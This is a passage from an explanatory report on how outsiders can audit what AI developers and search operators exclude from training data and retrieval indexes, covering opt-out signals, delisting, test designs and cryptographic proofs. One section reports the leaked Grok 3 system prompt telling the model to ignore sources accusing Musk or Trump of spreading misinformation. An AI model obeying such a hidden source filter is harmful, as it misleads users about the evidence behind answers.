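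The case for disclosure is that even a summary with little detail gives people somewhere to start. An illustrator who wonders whether Grok learned from her drawings may find a named source and a collection period to check, as Popular AI suggests. Naming a public dataset can also reveal a great deal about exclusions. If a developer lists FineWeb-Edu, anyone can look up the prompt and threshold used to filter it, and the tests behind them. If a developer lists a private pipeline, readers can't look up those details, so these laws reveal the most about developers who were already fairly open.

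The audits described earlier support both sides. Outsiders can find errors when developers publish a filter's rule in enough detail to run it again. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list because its creators had published the code, and Gururangan and colleagues could rebuild GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. Stranisci and Hardmeier could not do the same for ten other models, whose developers had described no harm filter. But finding errors did not lead to corrections. Baack found that the makers of widely reused corpora do not revise their filters after criticism, and neither the EU template nor AB 2013 would require them to.

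A published statement can also be wrong. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said so low a number "seems rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The doubt arose because the plaintiffs had lawyers, a hearing and a reason to look closely. Someone reading a public summary has none of these, and a vague summary may not even contain a number to question.

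On balance, the critics are right about the summaries that exist, and their argument is a reason to demand different facts more than a reason to demand none. A developer need not wait for the law to change. The EU form has optional boxes for comments, where a provider may go beyond the minimum. Here are two entries for the same imaginary filter:

| | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Probably enough for section 2.1 | "We used automated methods to select higher-quality pages from Common Crawl." |
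| With the optional box | "A classifier scored English pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. We kept those scoring 3 or more, which was 9 percent of tokens. Reviewers judged 14 percent of 400 random removals wrong. The exclusion record is linked here." |

The longer entry would let the clinic ask whether its page had scored a 2, and whether health pages were overrepresented among those wrongly removed. A competitor would learn less from the entry than from what Hugging Face published about FineWeb-Edu in 2024.

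## Auditing exclusions from retrieval indexes

The EU form makes disclosure about retrieval voluntary, so someone who suspects that an assistant can't find a page will usually have to test the assistant from outside. This is easier in one respect than auditing a training corpus, because many assistants link to their sources and a tester can repeat a question at will. But a link can be missing for many reasons, several of which look the same to the tester.

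### How a page drops out of an answer

If an assistant never cites a clinic's page on contraception, there are several possible causes, and each leaves different traces. The search system may not have crawled or indexed the page, or may rank it too low. The page may have been delisted for legal reasons, or the operator may have put it on a blocklist. The operator may also have given the model a written instruction to ignore certain sources, in which case the search can find the page but the model doesn't use it.

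| Cause | Trace outside the company | Trace in the operator's records |
|---|---|---|
| Never crawled | No visit from the crawler in the site's server log | No fetch, or a fetch that robots.txt ruled out |
| Not indexed | A visit in the server log, but no result even for the exact title | The decision and its reason, such as "duplicate" |
| Delisted by law | Missing only for one person's name, or only in some countries | The request, legal ground, region and date |
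| Blocked by the operator | The whole site missing for every query | The blocklist entry and who approved it |
| Ranked out of reach | Found by title but not by ordinary questions | The page's position for each query |
| Written instruction | Present in search, absent from answers. Sometimes a published or leaked prompt | The prompt's version history |

The clinic can see more than other outsiders because it has its own server log and can use the search companies' tools for site owners. One from Microsoft shows which of a site's pages Copilot and Bing's AI summaries cite, but a page with no citations could have dropped out at any stage. Even a page that appears in Bing's ordinary results may not be indexed for AI answers, since Microsoft's engineers distinguish the two kinds of indexing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026).

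Some exclusions are easy to check. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) explains that in the United States, Bing blocks online pharmacies on a public warning list kept by the Food and Drug Administration, so the owner of a missing pharmacy can check whether it is on the list. For topics that attract misinformation or manipulation, Bing often leaves pages in the index but ranks them lower, so that only people who clearly want them will find them. In a report on disinformation, Microsoft defends this restraint by arguing that over-moderating search could damage free expression and access to information.

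Someone scrolling through search results can still find a demoted page, but demotion can keep that page out of an AI assistant's answers altogether. Bing puts a notice at the bottom of the results page when it removes results, but Microsoft's description mentions no such notice for demotions.

### The Grok instruction

The best-known written instruction of this kind came to light in February 2025, when an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the system prompt for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. According to VentureBeat, this one included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

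Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. Fortune (2025) reported his explanation that an employee had added it, believing it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He said that xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out. To its credit, xAI had made its system prompts public, which allowed an outsider to find the line. But VentureBeat noted that Musk had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and that the backlash raised questions about whether the company was protecting his image instead. Whatever the motive, one employee could change which sources Grok used, and nobody inside the company caught the change before outsiders did.

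The instruction left the index unchanged. Someone who searched for one of the unwanted articles by title could still have found it, because the rule selected sources to ignore by what they concluded about two men. A newspaper ignored on misinformation could still be cited on the weather, so a test that covered only the weather would have missed the exclusion.

In July 2025 xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This instruction did not exclude any source outright, so counting missing links might not reveal it. Comparing dated copies of the system prompt would reveal both changes, if the published prompt is the one in use.

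### Delisting after Google Spain

In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must remove a link from the results for a person's name if that person asks and the information is inadequate, no longer relevant or excessive. The search engine has to weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the page. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, brought the case because a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to pay social security debts. The newspaper could keep the notices online, and they could still appear in searches that did not include his name.

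Microsoft's *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests* reports that Bing processed 9,453 requests between January and June 2026 under Europe's right to be forgotten and a similar Russian law. The requests concerned 46,510 web addresses. Bing delisted 45 percent of the addresses and refused to delist the rest.

| Country | Addresses requested | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21,027 | 56% |
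| France | 4,780 | 36% |
| Germany | 4,642 | 22% |
| Italy | 2,565 | 49% |
| Sweden | 2,464 | 48% |
| Denmark | 1,360 | 20% |

An auditor can't tell from these rates whether Bing treats Germans more strictly than Britons, because people in the two countries may ask for different things. That would require comparing similar requests, which outsiders cannot see. The half-year figures are also safer to use than the running totals, which are unreliable. Microsoft's total since 2014 was 434,592 addresses at the end of 2025 but 374,766 six months later, although tens of thousands of new ones had come in.

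Copyright holders have far more success. In the same six months, they asked Bing to remove 254.7 million addresses, and Microsoft accepted 99.71 percent. This may be largely because someone has to weigh two interests in a privacy request, while a copyright notice only has to be legally sufficient. It's unclear how many pages copyright requests remove from search results. Google handled more than five billion of these requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, and many were for pages that Google had never indexed.

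Supporters of delisting can point to people like Costeja González, whose settled debts would otherwise have appeared in searches for his name for the rest of his life. Publishers object that a private company decides what the public can find, often without hearing from them. Some of the secrecy around removals is deliberate. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority ordered Google to stop telling site owners which links it had removed and who had asked, because that exposed the person the removal was meant to protect. Presumably for a similar reason, Bing shows its notice about privacy removals on all search results pages in the countries concerned. An auditor therefore can't use the notice to detect a removal, and has to compare a search that includes the person's name with one that doesn't.

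Even that comparison may fail with an AI assistant, because assistants often turn a question into their own search terms. If those terms leave out the person's name, the search may return a delisted page, which the assistant may then use in an answer about the person.

### RT and Sputnik

Governments can also exclude a whole publisher. In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned companies from broadcasting content from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, or helping others broadcast it. The regulation lists cable, satellite, internet providers and video platforms, but not search engines. The European Commission told Google that the ban also applied to search results, because links help people reach the content. The public knows this because Google sent the Commission's message to Lumen, an archive of removal requests. Microsoft had already announced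 that Bing would show links to the two outlets only when a user clearly meant to visit them.

EU governments argued that the outlets were part of a propaganda campaign in support of the war. RT France challenged the ban, and in July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld it as proportionate, partly because it was temporary and reversible. The European Federation of Journalists opposed the ban as censorship that could backfire among the outlets' followers. Because the ban also applies to search, journalists and researchers who study Russian propaganda lose the usual way of finding it.

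The ban is relatively easy to test in search results, since RT's pages should be missing from a search in Berlin but not from one in New York. AI answers seem to be less consistent. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek had cited Russian state-attributed sources in about 18 percent of their answers to 300 questions about the war. Some of those sources were under EU sanctions. An auditor who checks only search results could conclude that a ban is working when an assistant is still citing the banned sites.

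### Propaganda networks and source ratings

A sanctions list makes clear who is on it, but it is harder to decide what to do about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots with questions based on 15 false claims that the network was known to have spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots had repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers.

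In August 2025 a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* reported much lower rates for four chatbots. About 5 percent of their answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites. The researchers found this happened mostly when a question was so obscure that reputable outlets had written little about it. If they are right, blocking the network would remove false claims without providing better information to replace them, and additional reporting would help more. NewsGuard's results support blocking, because they suggest the network can get its claims repeated just by publishing enough of them. The two studies' questions differed, so both sets of figures may be right.

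NewsGuard also sells its ratings, and Microsoft is among the companies that have licensed them. People make the ratings using published criteria, and NewsGuard says it contacts publishers before criticising them. Critics say a private company is gaining power over what everyone else can read. In a November 2024 letter to Microsoft, Google and others, Brendan Carr, soon to become chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". The company replied that its criteria are apolitical.

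*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) shows why this dispute is hard to settle with data. The study covers about 366,000 links that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave users between March and May 2025, nine percent of which led to news sites. Yang scored each outlet's politics by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter, and took quality ratings from a list that combines several raters, including NewsGuard. All three companies' models favoured outlets with left-leaning audiences and seldom cited low-quality ones.

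These two patterns could have one cause. If highly rated outlets tend to have left-leaning audiences, a system that selects for either quality or political leaning alone will produce both patterns. Yang's data can't show which kind of selection occurred, because they record only the outlets the models cited, not the ones they passed over.

### What citation audits miss

The same limit applies to most audits of AI search, though they are good at showing how much the systems differ. Yang measured how closely the models' choices of news outlets matched, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the Indian site indiatimes.com, and Perplexity's cited the BBC. When a page is missing from one assistant, a tester should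 therefore try the others before suspecting a problem with the page.

Sometimes an audit finds a whole kind of source missing. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares several systems on 11,000 queries. Social media and forums made up 13.4 percent of the domains in ordinary Google results, 8.5 percent of those in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above the results), and 0.0 percent of those Perplexity cited. A zero across so many queries suggests a rule excluding these sources more strongly than a low share would. The rule may not be Perplexity's, since the forums may have blocked it.

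A page that is in an assistant's index may also go uncited because the assistant shows few sources. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which tracked 651 queries from June to September 2026, found that ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1. Perplexity cited nothing in 96 percent of its answers, although in *Answer Bubbles* it had cited Wikipedia alone for 58 percent of queries. The two studies may have used different versions of Perplexity or accessed it in different ways. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) also warns that displayed citations may not be a full record of what a system retrieved, citing research that distinguishes the pages a model visited from those it cited.

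### Opt-outs for training, search and AI answers

Many pages are missing because their publishers asked for them to be excluded. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's standards body IPTC, tracks a sample of sites, of which 41.3 percent block Common Crawl's crawler and 38.5 percent block ByteDance's. A publisher who wants to refuse only training may also end up refusing search, which shows people a link to the page, or grounding, which fetches the page to support an answer.

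The Google-Extended setting keeps a site out of training and, according to PPC Land, out of grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. A clinic that used it only to avoid training will therefore also have removed itself from Gemini's grounded answers. In November 2026, Google added a separate page explaining what the setting covers, according to its *Changelog*.

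AI summaries in Google Search needed a different control. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports that Google has nine months to comply and plans to offer the control worldwide. During the consultation, Google warned in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that such controls can affect how people find information and how websites get found. Publishers doubt that the control will protect them much when so many readers no longer click on links.

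The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has spent nearly two years trying to agree on common terms for these preferences. The IETF argues that publishers should be able to object to a purpose rather than to AI in general, because search engines now use AI at almost every step. Its August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two purposes:

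| Purpose | Draft definition, in short |
|---|---|
| AI model training | Using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content |
| Search | Selecting content and directing users to where it is, with a link. Excerpts may help users judge relevance, but summaries don't count as search |

If the clinic refuses training and allows search, it has expressed no preference about whether an assistant may summarise its page, and the draft treats that preference as "unknown". The draft also resolves conflicts in favour of refusal, so if a website builder refuses training for all its customers, the clinic cannot allow it by adding a second statement. A companion draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), describes how sites could state their preferences in robots.txt or in a header sent with each page. The vocabulary draft states that it does not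 reflect consensus, and it leaves companies free to decide whether to follow a preference.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that covers only AI training, which Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site adds a group to robots.txt as if addressing a crawler named `__usage_ai-training`, and lists the paths it allows or disallows. For example, it can refuse training on everything except one folder. Existing rules do not carry over. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that even a rule addressed to all crawlers never counts as this signal.

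*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and that Google plans to do so early in the year. OpenAI gave a timeframe of "the coming months", and Anthropic had already begun to implement it. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs a month after it starts honouring the signal, so sites that rely on them will need to switch.

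The signal will not have the same effect everywhere, because Google will also apply it to grounding in Gemini, although the draft concerns only training. The same two lines could therefore keep the clinic out of Gemini's answers but not ChatGPT's. An auditor who finds a page in one assistant but not the other should read the site's robots.txt before accusing anyone of excluding the page.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal has no official status at the IETF but may become the usual practice because of who supports it. She regrets that it includes no equivalent for search. Google and Microsoft, which run nearly all of the web search market, could have given publishers one simple way to accept search and refuse training. She adds that the industry's attention has moved from training to the use of content in answers, which IETF participants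 are still arguing about.

Some people oppose more such controls. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public pages is essential to finding, preserving and analysing information. This matters to auditors because they often use crawlers to check which pages exist.

### A test from outside

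Suppose a group of clinics suspects that an assistant excludes pages about sexual health. The clinics' tester needs pages known to exist, because otherwise a missing result could just mean that there was no page to find. The tester chooses 100 pages on sexual health and 100 on other subjects, such as diabetes, and matches them in pairs by language, country, age, length and number of incoming links. Taking both pages of a pair from the same clinic works well, since a slow server or a site-wide opt-out would then affect both. But this pairing can't detect a ban on whole clinics, which would also remove both pages.

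The tester searches for each page in three ways: by its title and publisher, by a distinctive sentence, and by an ordinary question that the page answers well. If all three searches fail, the page is probably not in the index, but if only the question fails, the page probably ranks too low. The tester repeats each search over several days, with fresh accounts and from several countries, and records each country's results separately. Before starting, the tester writes down what will count as missing, such as a page that no title or sentence search finds in five runs.

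As an illustration, say that 30 of the 100 sexual health pages are missing and 5 of the 100 others. The gap is 25 percentage points, and its 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.10.

The true gap therefore probably lies between 15 and 35 points, which is too large to put down to chance. (This formula treats the groups as separate samples. An analysis that uses the pairs would usually give a slightly smaller margin.)

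The margin also holds only if the pages are independent cases. If each group's 100 pages came from 20 sites, five from each, and the index contained either all or none of each site's pages, the test would have 20 independent cases per group instead of 100. The margin would grow to 22 points, and the same gap would barely count as evidence. Testing one page from each of 100 sites is better than testing many pages from a few.

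Repeating a query reduces the number of pages that go missing by chance, though it doesn't add cases. If an indexed page appears in 60 percent of runs, it will be missing from all five about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). If it appears in only 30 percent of runs, that rises to 17 percent (0.7⁵). So if the assistant finds sexual health pages half as readily as the others, five runs could produce a 16-point gap in the share of pages missing, even if every page is in the index. The group would still have a reason to complain, but about how the pages are ranked rather than about their exclusion from the index.

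### Innocent explanations

Even a large and reliable gap doesn't prove that the operator decided to exclude the pages, so the tester should first check for other causes.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The publisher or its website builder opted out | Read robots.txt, the page's tags and its headers, and look for archived copies from before the test |
| The page is new, has moved or requires a login | Load it from several places and look for crawler visits in the server log |
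| The search engine kept another copy of the same text | Search for a distinctive sentence and see which site appears |
| The assistant answered without searching | Repeat the question with search switched on |
| The assistant read the page but did not cite it | Ask for more sources, and compare with ordinary search results |
| A family filter hid the page | Repeat the test with the filter off |
| Location or search history changed the results | Use fresh accounts and compare countries |

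These causes can affect one group more than the other. For instance, clinics may copy advice on contraception from a national health service more often than advice on diabetes, so the index may drop more of their contraception pages as duplicates. Some of the causes are themselves errors, such as a family filter that hides medical advice, but the clinics should complain about that filter and not about the index.

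### The logs that would settle it

After these checks, the tester may still have a gap that only the operator can explain. To explain it, the operator needs records of each step from the crawl to the answer. For each page, they should include the date and result of the last fetch, the decision on whether to index it, and any removal or blocklist rule that matched, with its region and legal ground. For each test query, they should include the search terms the assistant generated, the ranked results, the passages it gave the model, the system prompt version and the links it showed.

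With those records, the operator could sort the 35 missing pages by cause. These counts are invented:

| Cause in the log | Sexual health pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Site had opted out | 7 | 3 |
| Duplicate of another page | 5 | 2 |
| On the blocklist of adult sites | 14 | 0 |
| Indexed but never ranked high enough to appear | 4 | 0 |
| Total missing | 30 | 5 |

The blocklist accounts for 14 of the 25 points. If those 14 pages are medical advice, the operator wrongly excluded them and should correct the list. Opt-outs account for 4 points, and the clinics can reverse any they didn't intend. Duplicates account for 3 and ranking for 4. Without the log, the clinics would probably have blamed censorship for the whole gap, and the operator could have blamed robots.txt.

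The operator has to save the query records when the test is run, because rankings and prompts change and the same test a month later may give different results. It shouldn't keep such detailed records for everyone, since people ask assistants about their illnesses and marriages. Records of crawling, indexing and blocking contain no users' questions, so the operator can keep those for every page and save full query records only for accounts that testers have registered. But an operator could give registered accounts better results than it gives the public, so testers should run some of the same queries from ordinary accounts and compare the results.

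## Letting outsiders check the record

An operator's logs and a developer's exclusion records can settle a dispute only if the other side has reason to believe them. Publishing everything a filter removed would be the simplest check, but it is often impossible because the removed set may hold patients' diagnoses, pirated novels, images that are illegal to possess or instructions for growing a pathogen. Several methods let outsiders check some of the record without full publication, though most of them prove less than they seem to.

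### Searching what the developer kept

When a corpus is public, people can look for their own text in it. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable through a free website. The site covers the Pile, DCLM-Baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, and counts short phrases in less than half a second.

Suppose our clinic searches for a distinctive sentence from its contraception page. If the sentence appears in the 2025 snapshots but not in DCLM-Baseline, a filter may have dropped the page, or the pre-2023 crawls used to build DCLM-Baseline may never have included it. Search is more conclusive for people who object to their work being included, since a novelist who finds three pages of her book in a corpus has proof that they are there.

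The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool that searches a model's training data for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes how the tool highlights these passages and shows the documents that contain them, searching 3.2 billion documents for one Olmo 2 model. Small changes to the wording defeat this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables broke longer pieces of code into short, common fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first. *InfiniSearch* (2026) instead splits a paragraph into separate claims and searches for each one, which can find documents that say the same thing in other words.

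A developer can also let people query a corpus without publishing it. *Data Portraits* (2023) proposes releasing a Bloom filter, a compact table that people can search for a given string. A search always finds a string that was added, but occasionally reports a match for one that wasn't. The developers of the code model StarCoder released a filter built on 50-character strings. According to *StarCoder* (2023), it takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the data's size.

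A similar table for the removed set would let the clinic check its own page while the text stays private. But it would also let anyone test guesses, such as a sentence naming a person and a disease, so it is unsuitable for personal information. No search tool can show that the developer trained on the corpus it makes searchable.

### Rerunning the filter

If a developer releases its filter code, the clinic can run its page through the filter and see which rule the page fails. Researchers can do the same with millions of pages, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4's blocklist. These tests show what one version of the code does to a page, but not whether the developer used that version or whether its crawler fetched the page.

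Aggregate figures are safer to publish but harder to test. Readers can check whether the numbers agree with one another, which is how they can spot the mismatched percentages in *FLUX*. But if a developer reports an 18 percent error rate, readers can't tell whether it actually found that rate or whether its reviewers read anything.

### Inspection behind closed doors

A vetted auditor can read material that the public can't. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing, in which the developer trusts the checker with the training data, from certification, in which the checker never sees it. Auditing is much simpler, as long as the data stays where it is. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggest using computers that both sides trust and that have no network connection.

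The auditor should draw the sample from the removal log, because a developer could choose flattering entries. If 1 percent of the entries give a false reason, a random sample of 400 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). But a sample from the log can't reveal pages the developer left out of it. To find those, the auditor should draw a second sample of 400 addresses from the original crawl and ask what happened to each page. Each one should be in either the training corpus or the log.

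If the developer used Common Crawl, the auditor can draw those addresses from the public archive. If the developer used its own crawler, the auditor needs outside evidence of what it fetched, such as server logs from a few hundred volunteer websites.

The public still has to trust the auditor's result, and an auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. A regulator depends less on the developer's goodwill. The European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations of general-purpose models, and its AI Office sent its first information requests in August. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

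Even officials with legal power can miss a company's judgment calls because, as Martino Lena points out, companies don't have to label them. Officials should therefore ask for a filter's working log as well as the finished record.

### Committing to a list in advance

Auditors and regulators need to know that the list they are shown is the one that existed before anyone complained. A developer can guarantee this with a cryptographic commitment, a short number that fixes the list's contents without revealing them.

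The method relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 32-byte number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. It hashes the text of each removed page and writes an entry containing that hash and the rule that the page failed.
2. It sorts the entries by the pages' hashes.
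3. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last number is its root.
4. It publishes the root, with a date, before training starts.

Changing any entry would change the root. *PrivaDE* (2025) also puts different labels in front of entries and pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

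To prove that a page is on the list, the developer reveals its entry and the hashes needed to recompute the root. Proving that a page is absent takes two entries. Suppose a list has eight entries, with page hashes 08, 15, 23, 42, 57, 61, 79 and 90, and the clinic's page has the hash 50. If the page were on the list, it would be between 42 and 57, so the developer shows that those two entries are neighbours.

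| Entry revealed | Hashes supplied with it | What the clinic computes |
|---|---|---|
| 42, in position 4 | Entry 3; entries 1–2 combined; entries 5–8 combined | Entries 3–4, then 1–4, then the root |
| 57, in position 5 | Entry 6; entries 7–8 combined; entries 1–4 combined | Entries 5–6, then 5–8, then the root |

If both calculations give the published root, the entries are on the list. Their positions follow from whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. No entry can come between positions 4 and 5, so 50 is absent.

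Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to each path. For 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, the clinic would need two entries and two paths of 30 hashes each. At 32 bytes per hash, the paths total 1,920 bytes, so the clinic could check them on a phone.

The proof fails if the developer didn't sort the list, because 50 could then appear after 90. Someone has to check the order of the whole list once. An auditor could do this with only the page hashes, about 34 gigabytes for 2³⁰ entries. Another solution is a sparse Merkle tree, which reserves a fixed place for every possible hash, so the developer can prove that a page is absent by showing that its place is empty. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) uses such trees for clinical research data.

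Hashes also don't reliably hide short texts, such as phone numbers, because anyone who can guess the text can hash the guess and compare. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual protection, adding a secret random number to the text before hashing it. But if every entry has its own random number, nobody can work out where an absent page would have been. To prove that a page is absent, the developer can instead use a single secret key with a special hash function that lets it prove each result is correct without revealing the key.

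The list that the operator should commit to depends on the complaint. The clinic wants to query the list of removals, where it could find both its page and the rule that removed it. The novelist wants proof that her book is absent from the list of training documents. A retrieval index changes constantly, so the operator could publish a new root for its blocklist every day.

### A clean list and a different model

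The commitment proves what was on the list, but the developer could publish the root of a clean list and train on something else. An accurate list can also be misleading, because even a tiny change to a text gives it a completely different hash. If the developer removed the copy of a novel that came from the publisher's site but kept a pirated copy with one extra comma, the absence proof for the original would still succeed.

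Developers can narrow this second gap by standardising spaces and punctuation before hashing, and by hashing each passage as well as the whole document. This would catch many reposted copies, such as the news articles that remained after their publishers were removed in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but it wouldn't catch paraphrases.

Closing the first gap requires evidence about the training itself, which Choi and colleagues call a proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The verifier could repeat the entire run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the researchers looked for tests that require less.

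Their main test uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

If the developer trained on a batch of documents between two checkpoints, memorisation of those documents should be much higher at the second checkpoint. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits the finished model.

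The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. By testing 1 percent of the data, they could detect a developer skipping as little as 5 percent of the documents it claimed to have used in a stretch of training. These tests would add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches the verifier repeats.

To check a claim about exclusion, a verifier must do the opposite and look for documents that the developer used but did not declare. The memorisation test can't find these because the verifier doesn't know which documents to try. Repeating a suspicious stretch of training did reveal added data, but a modest amount in a few stretches could go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

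### Newer proofs of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software that makes undeclared data much harder to hide. The software runs alongside training and records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights at every update. It then reruns a random sample of updates to see whether the declared data produces the recorded weights. When it checked 1 percent of updates, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. It caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time the amount was large enough to poison a model.

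Rerunning a small random sample of updates could miss a falsified record of a single book, because one update of a large model can easily hold a whole novel. If each update has an independent 1 percent chance of a rerun, the software would catch at least one of 460 falsified updates 99 percent of the time, but a lone falsified update only 1 percent of the time. A developer could check more updates, but this would take more computation.

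The faster version of the system also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and a company with a lot at stake would have the access and the motive to try tampering.

Other researchers want to use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a system called ZkAudit lets a developer commit to its data and weights, prove that training on the data produced the weights, and later answer an auditor's questions about both. In principle, a developer could prove that no document in its corpus came from a given site while keeping the corpus secret.

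But proofs of training are slow to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, note that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by covering only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Its commitment also covers the data's sources and the rules for which examples were eligible, so it comes closer than most systems to proving that a developer followed an exclusion policy.

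Liang and colleagues' proof covers only the finished model. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove. This could stop a developer from giving an auditor a different model from the one it sells, but it doesn't directly show what was in the training data, which the auditor would have to infer from the model's behaviour.

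### Why a model's behaviour is weak evidence

Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document, usually by checking whether it predicts the document unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this can't produce convincing evidence against a commercial model. To accuse a developer fairly, someone has to know how often the test gives false positives. That requires knowing how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the document, and outsiders can't retrain it to find out.

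The substitutes Zhang and colleagues examine all have flaws. A newspaper could compare an old article with articles published after the model's training ended, but the newer ones mention newer events, so the model might predict them less well for that reason alone. An author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with Leo Osborne equally likely. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews and fan sites are full of the name.

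Recent experiments mostly support their caution. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of base training for a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, inserting one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The Allen Institute's own model served as the control, since it had trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents.

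Even with this ideal comparison, which no real accuser would have, their main test identified only 3.8 percent of newly inserted documents when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. Suppose a developer had used 100 of 1,000 disputed documents. The test would flag about four of those and nine of the 900 unused ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. A refined score with separate thresholds for each source raised the detection rate to 31.4 percent.

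Collections are easier to test. The researchers compared inserted documents with their held-out partners and needed only 13 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting training on the collection, at the usual 5 percent significance level. They needed 87 pairs when the comparison model was an earlier public checkpoint. A publisher with a large archive might therefore succeed where a single author would fail, but it would need matching documents that the developer never had and a suitable comparison model, which is usually unobtainable for a closed commercial model.

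Copies cause a different error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned models on news articles that often had several slightly different versions. They set a standard test to wrongly flag an article 1 percent of the time when no version of it was in the training data. When the model had trained on another version but not the one being tested, the test wrongly flagged the tested version 99.7 percent of the time. A positive result may therefore mean only that the model learned from a near-copy. If a publisher opted out and other sites republished its articles, the test could flag a developer that had respected the opt-out.

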